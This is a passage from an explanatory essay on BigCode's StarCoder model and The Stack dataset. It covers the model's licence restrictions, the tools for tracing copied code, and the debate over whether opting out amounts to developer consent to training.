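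Anyone who shares the model must pass on the restrictions, or similar ones with the same purpose, along with a copy of the licence and the model card, which describes the model's data, performance and limits. If they have changed the model, they must document their changes to at least the same standard. "Sharing" includes offering the model as an online service, and a new model trained on StarCoder's output counts as a modified version.

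The licence does not require users to switch to a newer model. BigCode adapted it from BigScience's licence but dropped the requirement that users make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. If BigCode released a version of StarCoder without a particular person's data, existing users could keep using the old one.

BigCode concedes that the model is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition, the usual standard, because that definition rules out restrictions on use. In *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, the FAQ for SantaCoder's earlier licence, BigCode uses "open" to mean that people can obtain, reuse and redistribute the model without paying royalties. BigCode also argues that a model's creators should do what they can to prevent harm from it. This position is coherent, but it means that developers who placed no limits on how others could use their code contributed to a model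 that has such limits.

The licence is hard to enforce. It reserves a right to restrict misuse remotely, but BigCode acknowledges that the model has no built-in mechanism for this. A company that hosts StarCoder can cut off a customer, but nobody can cut off someone running a downloaded copy. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the same difficulty and says other ways to enforce such licences are being explored. The licence is also a contract between the user and the licensor, so on its face it gives no rights to anyone else the user harms.

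Critics have doubted whether such terms could work. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell noted that the drafters of the BigScience version could have written stronger terms, and wondered how far its purpose was "expressing ethical concern as opposed to really going after unethical uses". The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* cites John Weitzmann of Wikimedia, who argues that use restrictions are ineffective. It also raises the problem of too many different licences.

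Supporters of the licences want more uniformity as well. The position paper *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary*, whose authors include Yacine Jernite and Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis of BigCode, calls for standard wording. BigCode's terms let each company rephrase the restrictions, which suits companies with existing contracts but makes it harder for users to know what they have agreed to.

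BigCode replies that the licence is one of several tools, including model cards and regulation, and does not cover every harmful use. BigCode also says that a contract can impose the same limits in countries whose laws do not. The restrictions will probably influence companies, which have lawyers and answer to customers, much more than the anonymous malware writers they also target.

### How users can trace copied code

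BigCode built two search tools to help users credit any code that StarCoder copies, and added them to its demonstration extension for the code editor VS Code.

The first tool quickly checks whether a passage occurs in the training data. It uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which strings are in a collection. BigCode took strings of 50 characters from the training data, used several mathematical functions to convert each one into positions in a long row of bits, and set the bits at those positions to 1. To check generated code, the tool calculates the positions for the strings in that code. If any of a string's bits is 0, BigCode never stored that string, and if all are 1, it probably did, although other strings may have set the same bits by chance. The filter takes up 26 GB, about 3% of the size of the data, but cannot identify the file a match came from.

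The user needs the second tool for that, a search engine over the full training set. It breaks code into short fragments and ranks files by how closely their fragments match the query. The results point to the original file and its repository, where the user can look up the licence.

Both tools have gaps. The quick check cannot detect short copies, and changing a variable's name can prevent a match. Neither tool separates a distinctive algorithm from the standard lines that appear in thousands of programs. Both cover only the files used in training. A match may also lead to someone else's copy of the code, whose stated licence can differ from the original author's.

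The user therefore has to run the search, judge whether the resemblance matters, find the right licence and comply with it. BigCode warns that other people may hold rights in the output, and its licence excludes any warranty that the model does not infringe them. A company that builds StarCoder into a product does not have to include the search tools, so its customers may never learn that a suggestion was copied.

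## Does a right to opt out amount to consent?

Nearly all the developers whose code is in The Stack have neither agreed to its use nor objected. BigCode took their silence as permission. Whether that silence is consent is separate from whether the training is lawful, since the law may allow a use that an author would have refused.

### BigCode's case and its evidence

BigCode let developers check whether their code was in its dataset and object if it was, which they can't do when a company keeps its training data secret. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, defended this approach in the Hugging Face discussion *Opt-out form*. He called The Stack a "great practical middle ground", large enough to train good models but more open and consensual than secret scraping.

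A developer thought the dataset should have been opt-in from the start. Delangue responded by asking whether it was better for companies to train in secret with no opt-out. The developer called this a false dichotomy, because BigCode could have asked for permission. Delangue's comparison shows that BigCode treated developers better than its competitors did, but not that the developers consented.

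Between January and March 2023, BigCode members also interviewed people at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, and in the Turing Way community. They ran workshops at Open Data Day and the Mozilla Festival. Hughes and colleagues report that 50 people took part, mainly from North America and Europe, including research scientists, software engineers and community managers. Most felt neutral or positive about training models on their permissively licensed work. All the participants liked "Am I in The Stack?", and no interviewee wanted to opt out.

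This is weak evidence about developers in general. The participants came from research organisations or had chosen to attend events about open data and data rights, so they were unlikely to include hobbyists who had never heard of BigCode. One of the governance card's authors also worked at the Turing Institute.

Even a random sample of 50 developers could include no objectors when many exist. If 5.8% of developers wanted to opt out, or 58,000 in a million, about one such sample in twenty would include none of them. The participants were also discussing permissively licensed work, so their answers don't extend to the unlicensed code that BigCode later added.

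Some people who used BigCode's first opt-out form said they wanted an opt-in instead, and some thought it unfair to use their code without paying them. Others feared legal liability if someone traced a model's output back to their work. Some thought their code was too poor to learn from, or knew that it contained personal data. Hughes and colleagues don't say how common each reason was. An opt-out fully satisfies someone who only thinks their code is bad, but not someone who wants payment or an opt-in.

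Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?*, also found support for opt-in. They surveyed 32 people who build, study or use code models, six of whom had opted out of The Stack. Three of those six proposed opt-in consent, and one participant said this should apply even to MIT-licensed code from before language models became widespread. The team emailed 50 people who had opted out, so the six who replied may hold stronger views than the rest.

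Opposition is much broader when the question is about copyrighted work in general. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners, in which 90% of the public and 64% of the practitioners opposed allowing companies to train on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent. Loakman and Lin recruited partly through Reddit and university mailing lists, and they did not ask specifically about code. Their results don't necessarily contradict BigCode's, because someone can accept training on work they have licensed for reuse and oppose it for everything else. That view would support the licence rule in v1 but not the one in v2 and v3.

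### What can BigCode infer from silence?

Few people opted out of The Stack, but this is weak evidence that the rest consented, because people rarely change defaults. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) examined 3.4 million websites in five European countries for signals asking AI companies not to train on their content. On platforms that turn the signal on by default, 60% to 95% of sites carried it. Where owners had to turn it on themselves, at most 2.1% did.

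If these figures reflected what owners wanted, opposition to training would have to be almost thirty times as common, or more, on the first kind of platform. The default is a more likely explanation. However, different platforms attract different customers, which may account for some of the difference. Shoptet, a large platform, had also introduced its default only weeks before Lawenda collected the data, so its customers had little time to change it.

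The same caution applies to opt-in. If only 2% of developers joined an opt-in dataset, most of the others would probably never have considered the question, so their absence would not show that they objected.

Silence is better evidence of agreement when people know they have a choice. BigCode did publicise the opt-out, but even developers who follow the subject can lose track of where their code goes. One respondent to Xu and colleagues' survey, who had opted out of The Stack, praised OLMo 2, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, for not using data without consent. Xu and colleagues point out that OLMo 2's makers had also used The Stack.

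### Does the MIT licence settle the matter?

BigCode has a stronger case for consent with permissively licensed code, because the code's owners explicitly gave everyone permission to reuse it. But many did so before code models existed, and BigCode's co-leader Leandro von Werra told VentureBeat in 2022 that open-source licences did not address consent to training.

Contributors to NixOS debated this in *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*. NixOS uses the MIT licence, which lets anyone use the software "without restriction". One participant asked why somebody who objected to training would contribute to such a project. The contributor who wanted to opt out replied that they wanted others to benefit from their work but had not agreed to its use as training data.

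The first participant had learned as a young free-software advocate to imagine their worst enemy using their code in the way they would like least. On this view, authors should publish only if the benefits outweigh that use. This is a strong argument about permission, because people who choose the MIT licence give up the right to approve each use, and the licence is useful because nobody has to ask. The permission therefore extends to uses the author never imagined.

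The objecting contributor also argued that The Stack breaks the licence's notice condition by separating files from their copyright notices, and that training models on those files breaks it again. Another participant replied that the condition covers only full copies and "substantial portions", which they thought a model was unlikely to reproduce. If that is right, the condition is a problem mainly for the dataset and for long copied passages in a model's output. The Stack records where each file came from, but it is uncertain whether that record can replace the notice.

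A commenter in *Opt-out form* distinguished permission from informed consent. They accepted that the Apache 2.0 licence was "effectively consent so far as copyright goes". But in research ethics, informed consent requires that people know the likely consequences of taking part. Apache 2.0 is about twenty years old, so by this standard its early users cannot have consented to training.

The argument is weaker for recent code. The Stack v3 includes code published up to August 2025, by which time nearly all programmers must have known about code models. But they still had no standard open-source licence that allowed everything except training.

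Informed consent can also go out of date. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) reports that almost all the creative workers interviewed thought AI could not yet replace their work, but many worried about what it might do later. Consent given once at the start might harm them as the technology improves. An opt-in dataset would have this problem too, unless people could withdraw their consent.

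The MIT licence therefore permits BigCode to use the code, subject to the notice condition, and BigCode can reasonably claim that the code's author consented in a general sense. But the licence does not show that the author knowingly agreed to training.

In many open-source projects, contributors keep the copyright in what they write and license it to everyone. A steering committee can set a policy for the repository, but it cannot consent on behalf of each contributor. Requiring everyone's consent would exclude almost every large project from the training data, since some contributors will be unreachable or will disagree. Letting the committee decide is the most workable option, because contributors can at least argue their case before it. The NixOS thread does not record what the project's committee decided.

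### Who should bear the burden?

An opt-out makes developers responsible for excluding their code. A request to BigCode has no effect on other datasets, so developers have more requests to make as more companies train models. The developer who argued with Delangue wanted a way to refuse everyone at once.

BigCode's best defence is that asking everyone first would have been extremely difficult. Xu and colleagues, who favour opt-in, concede that a typical dataset draws on millions of repositories, whose owners may not provide contact details. This explains why BigCode did not ask, but it doesn't mean that owners who said nothing agreed.

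The burden of opting out may also fall unevenly. Lawenda found that websites on a list of popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as other sites. Popular sites may have more staff to handle opt-outs, or more valuable content to protect. If repositories follow the same pattern, an opt-out will mostly serve well-known projects.

### Does the law require consent?

The arguments based on licences don't apply to unlicensed code. The developer who filed *Legal issue(s)* wrote that an opt-out process "is not a defense of copyright infringement". That is right if BigCode needed permission to copy the code, because a later chance to object is not permission. BigCode could still argue that the law did not require permission.

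European Union law also has an opt-out, which covers even unlicensed code. It allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that use. For online material, the reservation should be in a suitable form, such as one that machines can read. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to identify and respect these reservations.

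According to Lawenda, much of this was still unsettled in October 2026. The European Commission had consulted on technical standards for reserving rights but had not published a list of accepted ones. Courts disagreed about whether a plain-language statement was enough to reserve rights. The EU's Court of Justice had not yet decided whether the mining exception applies to training a language model at all.

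An opt-out request to BigCode does not fit well with the EU system for reserving rights, because it reaches only one organisation, whereas a reservation under EU law should reach anyone who mines the work. Websites usually express their reservations in robots.txt, a file that lists what automated crawlers may collect. A developer on GitHub does not control GitHub's robots.txt, and it is unclear whether a sentence in a project's README would count as a reservation.

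In the United States, AI companies rely on fair use, which allows some copying without the owner's permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) reported that two California judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025, though one said that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether fair use covers training generative AI is still an open question. The Supreme Court has not settled it, although one participant in the NixOS thread thought it had.

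The main American case about code concerns attribution. Developers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Codex and the coding assistant Copilot. Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub* lists several claims that the judge dismissed. Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that an appeals court heard the case on 11 February 2026. The appeal concerns whether the ban on removing copyright information applies only to identical copies. As of May 2026, the *Doe 1 v. Github* page on the case tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World listed no decision.

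If training is fair use, a copyright owner's refusal does not make it unlawful, so BigCode's opt-out gives American developers more control than copyright law does. Even then, the fact that a developer never opted out would not show that they had consented.

### What would the alternatives cost?

Training only on openly licensed work would address the objection about unlicensed code. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled 8 TB of openly licensed text from 30 sources and used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models. These performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of the same size, but those were already old in 2025, so the result does not show how much the restriction would reduce a leading model's performance. Kandpal and colleagues also concede that authors who choose an open licence have not necessarily considered its use for training.

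In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built a corpus of 211 billion tokens, 12.6% of it from The Stack v1. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model performed nearly as well as models trained on less restricted web data, though the best of those scored higher overall. But the corpus also includes government works and machine-generated text, and they designed it to reduce legal risk rather than to obtain consent.

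Limiting training to permissively licensed code excludes much of the available material, since about four in five repositories in the v1 count had no detectable licence. In BigCode's own experiment, small models trained only on permissive code solved about 16% fewer problems. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 32 respondents would accept either no accuracy loss or a loss of at most 10%.

**Licences that address training** would make an author's wishes clearer. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (2023) suggested that developers state whether others may train on their code, and asked whether existing licences needed revising. Xu and colleagues recommend licences that forbid AI training. Like OpenRAIL-M, such licences would not count as open source, and many contributors may have to agree before a shared project can adopt one. Where copyright law lets people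 train on code without permission, the ban would also have little force. A licence that expressly invited training would be much better evidence of consent, but the dataset could at first include only projects that had adopted it.

A machine-readable signal in each repository would let developers refuse once, without tracking down every dataset. It would also carry over to later forks, which BigCode's opt-out does not cover. If repositories without a signal could still be used, the loss of data would probably be small, since only 0.7% to 3.8% of the websites on Lawenda's national lists opted out. But among 131 of the most popular German sites, 31% opted out, so a code dataset might lose a disproportionate share of its best-known projects.

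The signal would work only if model builders respected it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) cites studies showing that AI developers often fail to check such preferences, ignore them or deliberately get around them. Code hosts could set the signal for all their users, but the choice would then be the host's. The code-hosting service SourceHut (2026) has accused model makers of disregarding authors' wishes, but its new rules restrict AI-written code on its site and don't create a signal about whether code may be used for training.

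**An opt-in dataset** would provide the clearest consent but probably the least data. Delangue said it would be great to have one and offered to help anyone willing to lead the work. As a rough guide, suppose 2.1% of owners joined, the highest rate Lawenda found for a setting that people must turn on themselves. If their repositories were of average size, v3's training set would shrink from 4.9 trillion tokens to about 100 billion, half the size of v1's. The remaining code would also over-represent people enthusiastic about AI.

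More people might opt out if GitHub asked everyone who created a repository whether to allow AI training on it. The internet company Cloudflare already asks owners of new domains whether to block AI crawlers, and Lawenda considers this kind of prompt the best way to record an informed choice. The prompt would not reach owners of abandoned repositories.

**Conditions on access** are another way to protect authors. Software Heritage (2023) set three conditions for cooperating with model builders who wanted to train on its archive: they had to release their models under an open licence, identify the training data precisely and, "where possible", let authors exclude their code before training began. BigCode accepted these conditions and used the archive for v2. The archive's later summary of the third condition omits "where possible" (Software Heritage, 2025).

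A developer who posts as see shy jo called that condition "too weak" and a fig leaf for extracting value from other people's work. Ludovic Courtès, a developer of the GNU Guix package manager, answered similar criticism by saying that Hugging Face could have scraped the code without asking anyone. This also weakens the scheme, because a model builder who dislikes the conditions can collect the code elsewhere. Hugging Face no longer needed the archive's cooperation for v3, but it kept the opt-out.
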